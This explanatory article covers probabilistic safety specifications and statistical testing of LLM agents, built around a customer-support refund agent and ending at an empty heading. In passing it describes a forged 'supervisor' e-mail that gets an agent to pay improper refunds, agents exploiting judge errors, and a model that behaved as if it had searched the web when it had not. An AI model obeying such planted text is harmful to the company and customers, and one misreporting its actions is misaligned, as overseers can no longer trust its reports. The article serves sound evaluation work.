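# Probabilistic and Statistical Specifications for Systems with Random Outputs

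## What a probabilistic specification states

A probabilistic specification sets an upper limit on the probability of a defined bad event when a system receives inputs from a given distribution. People write these specifications for systems, such as large language models, whose outputs vary between runs and whose possible inputs can't all be listed in advance. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Lumos*, a programming language for writing and testing such specifications: on prompts from a distribution that tends to elicit harm, the model's response is safe with probability at least 0.99. The bad event is an unsafe response, and the tolerance, the largest failure rate the specification permits, is 0.01.

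A rule of the form "the system never does X" is simpler than a probabilistic one because a single counterexample refutes it. Refuting the claim that the probability of an unsafe response is at most 0.01 requires counting failures over many runs. The case for accepting this added complexity depends on how language models produce text.

### Why "never" usually fails

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, usually between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

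$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Lower values of T, the temperature, concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

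Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero, because an exponential is always positive. A string's probability is a product of these positive numbers, so under full sampling every string that fits the length limit can occur, and a claim that one of them never occurs is strictly false. This hardly matters for a single string. For example, if a forbidden command has 20 tokens and each has probability 1 in 1,000, the command has probability 10⁻⁶⁰. But small probabilities accumulate over a long text. If implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens avoids all of them with probability 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million.

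For this reason, most deployed systems exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9. Many strings then have probability exactly zero. This doesn't guarantee that a bad event such as an improper refund never happens, because many different conversations can usually lead to it. In some of them, a plausible story from the customer may make the refund command the most probable continuation, which truncation always keeps.

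Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output a fixed function of the input. In practice, servers can return different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero. The server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

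Even fully deterministic greedy decoding does not reduce the uncertainty about inputs. Each input either always fails or never fails, but nobody knows which ones fail. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also points out that greedy decoding hides the variation that sampling would show. Someone who tests with greedy decoding and then releases a product that samples has therefore tested a different system from the one released.

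### The refund agent

Suppose a language model works as a customer-support agent. It reads customers' messages, writes replies and calls tools, including an identity check and a refund function. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a month and must not refund anyone whose identity it has not checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers specify and enforce rules for such agents, cites a similar rule, that authentication must precede data access. It also lists unauthorized financial transactions among the irreversible effects of an agent's plan.

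Let B stand for the bad event, a refund that goes out before an identity check has succeeded, and let D stand for the distribution of conversations. The specification is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,B\,] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{shown with confidence } 1-\delta .$$

Nothing in mathematics fills in this template. Someone has to choose five things, here with values that serve only as illustration:

| Part | Choice for the refund agent |
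|---|---|
| Unit counted | One conversation |
| Bad event B | A refund before a successful identity check |
| Input distribution D | The conversations that customers will start next month |
| Tolerance ε | 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence level 1 − δ | 95 percent |

The unit is the easiest of these to leave vague, and changing it greatly changes what the number means. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per conversation permits 100 improper refunds in an average month. The same rate per reply permits up to ten times as many bad conversations if each conversation has ten replies. Per month, 1 in 10,000 would be extremely strict. Even a 1 percent limit on the chance of any improper refund in a month requires a rate of about 1 in 100 million per conversation, if conversations fail independently. Chaudhary and colleagues state the unit explicitly in one of their examples. It is a conversation of three turns, which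 counts as safe only if the judge, the program that decides whether the bad event occurred, passes all three replies.

### Tolerance and confidence

The tolerance ε applies to the agent, while δ applies to the test. A bad agent can pass the test by chance because the tester sees only a sample of its conversations.

Suppose that a tester computes an upper bound on the failure rate by a method that is right at least 95 percent of the time, and passes an agent if the bound is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Now give this tester 200 agents whose true failure rates are all above 1 in 10,000. On average, no more than ten of them pass. That is all that δ = 0.05 promises. In particular it does not follow that 95 percent of the agents that pass are acceptable, since in this example none of them is. Nor does δ have anything to do with the share of conversations that go wrong. (Lowering ε is also much more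 expensive than lowering δ: the number of test conversations grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.)

In the phrase "probably approximately correct", or PAC, "approximately correct" means that the failure rate is at most ε, and "probably" means that the procedure achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) illustrates it with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Someone draws marbles at random and wants to see the types that make up all but 1 percent of the urn. No number of draws can guarantee this, because they might all turn up the same type. But Valiant proves that, whatever the proportions, after 2h(S + ln h) draws the types not yet seen make up less than 1/h of the urn, with probability above 1 − 1/h.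 For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. Here ε is the 1 percent of the urn that the sample may miss, and δ is the 1 percent chance that it misses more. Valiant used h for both to keep the statements short, and remarked that two parameters would be more precise.

Probabilistic specifications draw on two traditions besides Valiant's work on learning from examples. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for statements such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 0.01". Software can check such a statement by calculating from a model whose probabilities are given, so the check involves no test sample and no δ. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate and assumes little about where the cases come from.

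### Where the randomness comes from

In the refund example, customers send different inputs, the model samples its tokens, and the environment varies, as when the identity service times out or the order database returns an old record. The probability that ε bounds covers all three sources of randomness. The tester also draws one set of test conversations rather than another, and δ accounts for that draw.

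It helps to write p(x) for the per-input failure probability, which is how often the bad event occurs if the same conversation x runs again and again. The failure rate p is the average of p(x) over D. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into a part due to the questions and a part due to the answers. Applied to a bad event that either occurs or does not, the split is

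$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \operatorname{E}_x[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,].$$

The variance of p(x), which Wang calls data noise, measures how much inputs differ from one another. The other term, prediction noise, measures how much repeated runs of one input differ. Running each conversation many times averages out prediction noise but does not reduce data noise. In Wang's example, a model answers every true-or-false question deterministically and gets half of all possible questions right. Its score on a random set of 100 questions still has a standard deviation of 5 points. Changes in the environment between runs add to prediction noise. A test bench whose identity service never times out removes this variation, so it may miss the failures that matter.

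Every calculation of confidence also assumes something about how the test cases relate to one another, usually that they are independent draws from one distribution. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, this requires every tool in the test, including the judge, to start each run with nothing carried over from earlier runs and to behave the same way throughout. For example, the runs are not independent if a successful identity check in one test conversation leaves the account marked as verified for the next. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the runs do not come from one distribution.

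Conformal prediction needs only a weaker condition, exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are 2,000 conversations drawn at random without replacement from last month's million, although they are not quite independent, since no conversation can be drawn twice. The month's conversations in order of arrival are not exchangeable if a fraud ring became active in the third week.

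### Averages, single inputs and families of distributions

So far the bound has applied to an average. Two stronger statements look much like it:

- **Average guarantee:** the average of p(x) over the distribution D is at most ε.
- **Per-input guarantee:** p(x) is at most ε for every input x.
- **Family-wide guarantee:** the average of p(x) is at most ε under every distribution in a stated family.

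Two refund agents might each fail in 1 conversation in 10,000. The first has the same failure probability, p(x) = 1/10,000, for every conversation. The second fails only when the conversation contains a certain kind of message, such as a forwarded e-mail in which a "supervisor" approves the refund. One conversation in 10,000 contains such a message, and the agent then always pays. Both agents satisfy the average guarantee, but only the first satisfies the per-input guarantee. A test that runs each fresh conversation once cannot tell them apart, however long it goes on, because each run fails with probability 1/10,000 for both agents, so the tester would have to repeat the conversations that failed.

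Once customers learn that the forwarded e-mail works, its share of conversations may rise to 1 in 100, and the failure rate of the agent with the blind spot would rise a hundredfold with it. The evenly unreliable agent fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations under any mix of customers, but someone who can start 10,000 conversations with it has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one improper refund.

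In real models, failures seem to be concentrated on certain inputs and partly random on those inputs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) in different runs. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, complied in 5.9 percent of its responses, but its reported compliance rate was 45.9 percent on the 112 prompts about copyrighted material. If both figures use the same labels, those prompts account for nearly all of its compliance. Some of the changes in verdict come from the judge rather than the model, and 20 runs per prompt are too few to detect a failure probability near 1 in 10,000.

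Sampling inputs cannot establish a per-input guarantee over all conversations, since most of them will not be in the sample. A tester can, however, replace the repeated runs of each sampled input with a calculation. Chaudhary and colleagues combine random sampling of prompts with a verifier that covers a model's whole output distribution for one prompt. They report, with 95 percent confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private e-mail information under adversarial prompts. This result is still an average over prompts, but it no longer depends on which tokens happen to be sampled.

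The family-wide guarantee lies between the other two. It is the same as the average guarantee if the family contains only D, and the same as the per-input guarantee if the family contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one input. With a family between these extremes, the company might require the tolerance to hold for any share of forwarded e-mails up to 1 in 1,000, and the agent with the blind spot would then fail. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) aims for a guarantee over a family of conditions in its work on safeguarded AI.

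PAC theory does not by itself supply a family-wide guarantee, even though Valiant's definition holds "for all distributions", because of the order of the quantifiers. The definition first fixes a distribution, then guarantees a small error under that distribution for a learner given examples drawn from it. The same guarantee for another distribution requires a new draw of examples. A family-wide guarantee requires one agent, tested once, to stay within the tolerance under every distribution in the family. Test conversations from D alone cannot show this without a further argument about how much the failure rate can change when the distribution changes.

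## Defining the bad event and measuring it with an imperfect judge

The refund agent's bad event is a refund before a successful identity check, but this definition is ambiguous for some real conversations. A customer may pass the check for her own account and then get a refund on her brother's order. The agent may write "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund function, or it may call the function and have the payment system reject the payment. The tester has to decide how to classify such cases before counting failures, because different decisions give different failure rates.

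One possible definition uses only the log of the agent's tool calls:

> The bad event occurs in a conversation if the log shows a completed refund to an account and no earlier successful identity check for that account in that conversation.

Under this definition, the refund on the brother's order is a failure, but the rejected payment and the empty promise are not. The company may well want a separate limit on false promises. "Refund" must also cover every tool that moves money, or an agent could pay people through goodwill credits without violating the rule. A yes-or-no event counts a $5 refund the same as a $5,000 refund unless the company weights failures by severity.

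A developer can ask a language model to turn the rule into a formal check, but the check may look right and mean something else. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of such translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. It therefore helps to write a few conversations with known answers, such as the one about the brother's order, and run the check on those first.

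### What different judges can decide

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as any function that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. The judge can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics is the same for each, but they make very different errors.

A word list finds exact strings. If it contains "refund approved", it flags "I can't mark this refund approved until you verify your identity" and misses "the money is on its way". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both negation and equivalent wordings in a checklist for people who build tests of agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that flaws in string matching inflated agents' scores on the WebArena benchmark by 5.2 percent.

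An executable check on logged actions suits the refund rule much better, because it tests what the agent did rather than what the agent said it did. It fails when the log omits something relevant or when the check tests the wrong thing. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes impossible requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The empty agent would also satisfy the refund specification, because it never refunds anyone. A limit on bad events therefore needs a separate measure of usefulness.

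Model judges can decide questions of meaning, such as whether a reply misleads the customer, but they interpret the question differently. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six model judges the same replies and asked whether each reply refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of culture. The judges were more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. This reflects a different definition of "unsafe" more than a mistake, and the instructions to the judge should have specified which definition to use.

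Human raters usually supply the labels that count as true. Raters disagree, so a specification that relies on their labels needs a written rule for resolving disagreements.

### Sets of outputs and safety properties

The specification names the set of forbidden outputs and permits everything else. For example, when a customer who has not proved her identity asks for a refund, the agent may ask for her order number, send a security code, explain the policy or pass her to a colleague, in any of thousands of wordings. A test that compares the reply with one model answer would count most of these permitted replies as failures.

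Some forbidden sets have a useful property. Nazeri and colleagues call a set Λ of token sequences a safety set if

$$y \in \Lambda \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is a prefix of } \hat y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat y \in \Lambda .$$

In words, once the text so far violates the rule, every continuation violates it too. The refund rule has this property if the sequence includes tool calls and their results, because an identity check made after the refund is sent does not undo the violation.

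A rule might require any reply that quotes a refund amount to also state the processing fee. A reply that has so far given only the amount breaks this rule, but the next sentence can fix it. Similarly, no unfinished conversation can violate the rule that the customer must get an answer before the conversation ends. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, a requirement that something good must eventually happen is called a liveness property and is distinguished from a safety property.

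Software that monitors a safety property can stop the conversation at the first violating prefix, because nothing the model writes next can undo the violation. If the property is repairable, stopping there might cut off a reply that was about to become acceptable.

A model judge may violate the prefix condition by flagging the first half of a reply but not the whole reply. The tester can enforce the condition by counting a reply as bad if the judge flags any prefix of it. But each extra check can add false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly flags 0.5 percent of good replies, together they can wrongly flag up to 5 percent.

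### Properties that no single output can violate

Equal treatment is a property of several outputs taken together. If the agent refuses a goodwill credit to a customer named Aisha, nobody can tell from that conversation alone whether it would have given one to a customer named Emily.

Chaudhary and colleagues published the first certification of counterfactual bias in 2024 and describe it again in *Lumos*. Their method treats each set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention as a single case. The model answers every prompt in the set, and the judge decides whether the answers, read together, show bias. Each set gives a yes-or-no result, so an ordinary probabilistic specification applies to randomly drawn sets. The certificate is a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. The prompts can include random jailbreaks, which are texts meant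 to get past a model's safety training.

Even people find it hard to judge such a set. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports a bias rate of 26 percent on paired questions, with a 95 percent interval from 20 to 31 percent, but the rate differed significantly between human graders.

Random outputs add a further difficulty. Suppose that an agent decides every goodwill credit by the toss of a coin. It treats all groups identically, yet its two answers to a matched pair of customers differ half the time. Running the same prompt twice shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. Another remedy is to compare rates instead of pairs. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) measures the gap

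$$d_M(X) = M(X) - \overline{M},$$

where M(X) is an error rate on examples about one group and M̄ is the mean of that rate over all groups. The coin-tossing agent has a gap of zero. So does an agent that favours one group in complaints about late deliveries and disfavours it equally in complaints about damage, which comparisons of pairs would reveal. A limit on the gap is also not a limit on the probability of a bad event. To test it, one needs a confidence interval for a difference between rates.

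### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

The log settles the refund rule only if it records the identity check. Suppose instead that customers answer security questions in free text and the agent decides whether the answers match. The company then has a model judge read every conversation. The judge's sensitivity s, the share of real failures that it flags, is 90 percent. Its false-positive rate f, the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags, is 0.5 percent. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a month looks like this:

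| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversations | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |

The judge flags about 0.51 percent of conversations, which is about 50 times the true failure rate. Only 90 of its 5,090 flags, or 1.8 percent, mark real failures.

If s and f are known, simple algebra removes the distortion. The flagged rate r consists of real failures that the judge catches and good conversations that it flags by mistake:

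$$r = s\,p + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.0050895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.0001, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The correction requires s and f to differ, because otherwise a flag carries no information.

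The raw flagged rate is too high when the failure rate p is below f/(f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. This threshold comes from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), restated in the notation used here. For the refund judge, the threshold is 4.8 percent. Even a judge that misses many failures will therefore usually overstate the rate of a very rare event.

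### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the bound

In practice the company has to estimate s and f from conversations that humans have labelled. Suppose that it has m₁ confirmed failures and m₀ confirmed good conversations, as well as n conversations with only the judge's verdict. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which for failures reads

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

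With generous amounts of data, the three terms contribute very unequally:

| Quantity estimated | Data | Standard error it adds to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate r | 1,000,000 judged conversations | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| False-positive rate f | 10,000 confirmed good conversations | 7.9 in 10,000 |
| Sensitivity s | 100 confirmed failures | 0.03 in 10,000 |

The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is about 14 in 10,000, although the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Almost all of this gap comes from uncertainty in f. An error in s rescales the estimate slightly, while an error in f shifts it by about the same amount as the error. If the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.50 percent and it is really 0.51, the estimated failure rate doubles. If it is really 0.49 percent, the estimate is negative. Reducing f's contribution to the standard error to 1 in 10,000 would require more than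 600,000 confirmed good conversations. With that much human labour, the company would not need the judge. If people checked 30,000 randomly drawn conversations and found no failures, that would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a pass-or-fail test on the same idea in *Noisy but Valid*. They convert the tolerance ε into a flagged rate, f + (s − f)ε, and pass the model only if its observed flagged rate is lower than that by a margin that covers all three sources of error. For the refund agent, the test would have to distinguish a perfect agent, with a flagged rate of 0.500 percent, from one exactly at the tolerance, with a flagged rate of 0.509 percent. Their simulation used a tolerance of 25 percent, which makes the task far easier, and they warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures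 are rare.

Both papers also give a condition for a corrected judge to be more precise than the same number of human labels without a judge. When the failure is rare, with a rate near the tolerance, and the judge's sensitivity is 90 percent, both conditions reduce to f < 0.72p, so the false-positive rate has to be lower than the failure rate. The refund judge would need to flag fewer than about 7 good conversations in 100,000, but it flags 500. The condition is less strict for common events, but Lee and colleagues found that none of seven current judges met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

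### Measured error rates

Three papers compare a judge's labels with human labels in enough detail to calculate both kinds of error. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audits a judge of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. *SARSteer* (2025) audits a judge of replies from audio-language models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) audits a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point.

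| Source | Positive cases missed | Negative cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (13.7%) |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 9 of 70 (12.9%) | 3 of 94 (3.2%) |

At the false-positive rate in *SARSteer*, the refund company would get about 137,000 false flags a month. The rate in use may be lower, because test samples often contain more difficult and unsafe cases than ordinary traffic does. But it would have to fall by a factor of more than a thousand to meet the condition above.

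Other judges err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant answers, by as much as twenty to one for Fanar, while ChatGPT mostly over-flagged. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) agreed closely with one human annotator, with a κ of 0.86 on 185 responses (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But 185 responses are too few to measure rare failures well. A judge that made no false flags on 185 good responses could still have a false-positive rate as high as 1.6 percent.

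A judge's error rates can also change with the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f for Mistral Large as a judge of biology answers from two models, and found 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. On Gemma 3's answers, the judge was hardly better than guessing. The correction divides by s − f, so a small value magnifies calibration errors. In one comparison, sharing calibration data between the two models made the better model look clearly worse. A company that updates its refund agent therefore cannot assume the judge's old error rates still hold, and Fiedler recommends checking s − f separately for each model.

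### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating s and f. Humans label a small random sample, the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one, and the small sample shows how far the judge's average is off. A later version, PPI++, estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat p = \bar Y_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(\hat r_{\text{large}} - \hat r_{\text{small}}),$$

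where Ȳ is the failure rate according to the humans and the two r̂ are the judge's flagged rates on the two samples. Suppose that humans find that 5.2 percent of 1,000 conversations misstate the refund policy. The judge flags 7.0 percent of the same conversations and 6.4 percent of a million others. The small sample seems to contain slightly more bad conversations than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 4.6 percent. With λ = 0 the method ignores the judge, and PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance.

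How much this saves depends on how common the failure is. With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's labels. For the refund judge and a failure rate of 5 percent, it falls by about 80 percent, as if the company had five times as many human labels. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, almost every flag is false, so the best λ is close to zero and the variance falls by only 1.6 percent.

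Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction also rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when failures are more common in the calibration data than in the test data, as long as s and f are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this case because it assumes that the average difference between human and judge labels is the same in both datasets. But it is safer when the judge's behaviour depends on the model being tested, since it normally uses fresh human labels for that model.

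Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, jointly estimate the failure rate, s and f, restricting s and f to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent against comparable methods, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The method introduces some bias to lower the variance. That may be worthwhile for an estimate, but a certificate needs a bound that holds as often as its stated confidence level.

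For rare failures, two-stage review makes better use of human time. The judge reads all 1,000,000 conversations and humans read only the 5,090 that it flags. They confirm 90 failures, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity gives 90/0.9 = 100 failures in the month. The false-positive rate no longer enters the calculation. The standard error falls from 7.9 to about 0.1 in 10,000, and humans label about half as many conversations as the 10,000 good ones used before. But if reviewers wrongly confirm just 1 percent of the false flags, the estimate rises from 100 failures to about 156.

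Two-stage review still depends on the judge's sensitivity, which can't be estimated from the flagged conversations alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges close to chance on replies to adversarial attacks, but its human labellers saw only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged. Sampling the unflagged conversations helps little, because only about 1 in 100,000 of them is a failure. A reviewer who reads 5,000 has about a 5 percent chance of finding one. The company therefore has to plant failures, by writing them or provoking them in tests, and count how many the judge catches. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if training has taught the agent to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches 90 percent of the planted failures but only 45 percent of the real ones, the estimated failure rate will be half the true rate.

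## Choosing the distribution of inputs

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate describes a system and a distribution of inputs together. Suppose that 99 percent of the refund agent's conversations come from ordinary customers, and the agent wrongly pays out in 1 of every 100,000 of them. The other 1 percent come from hostile users, who get an improper refund in 1 conversation in 100. The failure rate is

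$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1.1}{10{,}000}.$$

If hostile users make up 5 percent of the traffic, the rate rises to about 5.1 in 10,000, even if the agent stays the same. The rate stays within the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 only while the hostile share is below about 0.9 percent. Whether the agent meets its specification therefore depends partly on the share of hostile users.

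The weather had a similar effect in a driving test by Chaudhary and colleagues. They showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The 95 percent interval for the model's accuracy was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and 3 to 10 percent in hard rain. Some of these failures are debatable. In one, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. An average over both conditions would depend mostly on how often it rained in the test. But the same model was better in rain at deciding whether to brake for a barrier, with an interval of 79 to 90 percent in rain and 49 to 61 percent in clear weather.

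### Operational profiles and design domains

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Briand (2010) explains that reliability assumes a specified environment, so a test supports claims about the field only if it resembles field conditions. An operational profile is one way to describe those conditions. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his telephone example, answered voice calls without a pager have probability 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. The tester then draws test cases at random with these probabilities.

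A profile for the refund agent might list order-status questions, refund requests and complaints. But "refund request" covers both a polite question about a late parcel and a forwarded e-mail from a made-up supervisor, and the agent may fail a thousand times more often on one than on the other. The profile has to divide such classes further or describe realistic variation within them, and both are much harder for free text than for telephone calls.

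A list of functions also leaves out the order in which people use them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a usage model that includes this order. It is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. For example, after asking for a refund, 70 percent of customers might give an order number and 5 percent might say they have lost their phone. Random walks through the chain produce test conversations. Unless the states record the number of failed identity checks, the probabilities of the next step are the same for a customer who has failed two checks as for one who has failed none.

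In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a safety claim applies. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) extends the idea to agents built on language models. It defines the domain as a certified set of world states with five dimensions: the physical surroundings, the sensors, the context (such as the time of day), the authorization rules and the social norms. The guarantees lapse outside this domain, and a fallback restricts the agent's plan or calls a person. For example, a care robot's domain includes a dim corridor, where a speed limit applies, but a room where a clinical procedure is under way is off limits.

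The refund company might limit its claim to English text chats about orders under $500, while the identity service is responding. It still needs a profile, because two companies with the same domain can have very different customers. The limit helps only if software can detect when a conversation falls outside the domain. Software can easily detect an outage but not a customer's dishonesty, so the domain has to include hostile users. The company should also report how many conversations it hands to people, since almost any agent looks safe in a narrow enough domain.

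### Logs and simulated deployment

Last month's logs are the obvious source for the refund agent's input distribution. They contain misspellings, abandoned chats and strange requests that a test author would be unlikely to invent. Their main weakness is that they record conversations with the old agent.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to test a model before its release. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model and delete everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader with fixed instructions checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the real rate, which the same grader measures after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026)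 presents the method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual tests did so 7 times. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

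A much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was in the categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases in which a company most needs a new test. It was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

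The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the previous model's conversations were a fairly good substitute for the new model's. Even with an error of that size, though, the real rate could be 1.25 in 10,000 when the forecast was 0.5 in 10,000, which would exceed the refund agent's tolerance.

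The age of the logs also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may be the better sample.

Logs also omit some users and conversations. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning fraud may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat or refuse consent, so the sample may contain too few hostile users. Outsiders usually have no logs, but they can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent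 private data.

The refund agent's bad event is an action, which makes it harder to test than ordinary chat, because a test copy can't be allowed to pay out real money. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank handles this when testing customer-support agents. Tools that change anything return invented responses in the correct format, while read-only tools may stay live. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, and ran 100 conversations in less than ten minutes. But it did not test delays, stored data or the effects of actions, and 100 conversations are far too few to measure a rate near 1 in 10,000.

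Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic substitute on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second language model simulated the tools' responses, and a third was given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Sessions that look real can still produce a different failure rate, so OpenAI would also need to compare the failure rates.

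### Distributions written as programs

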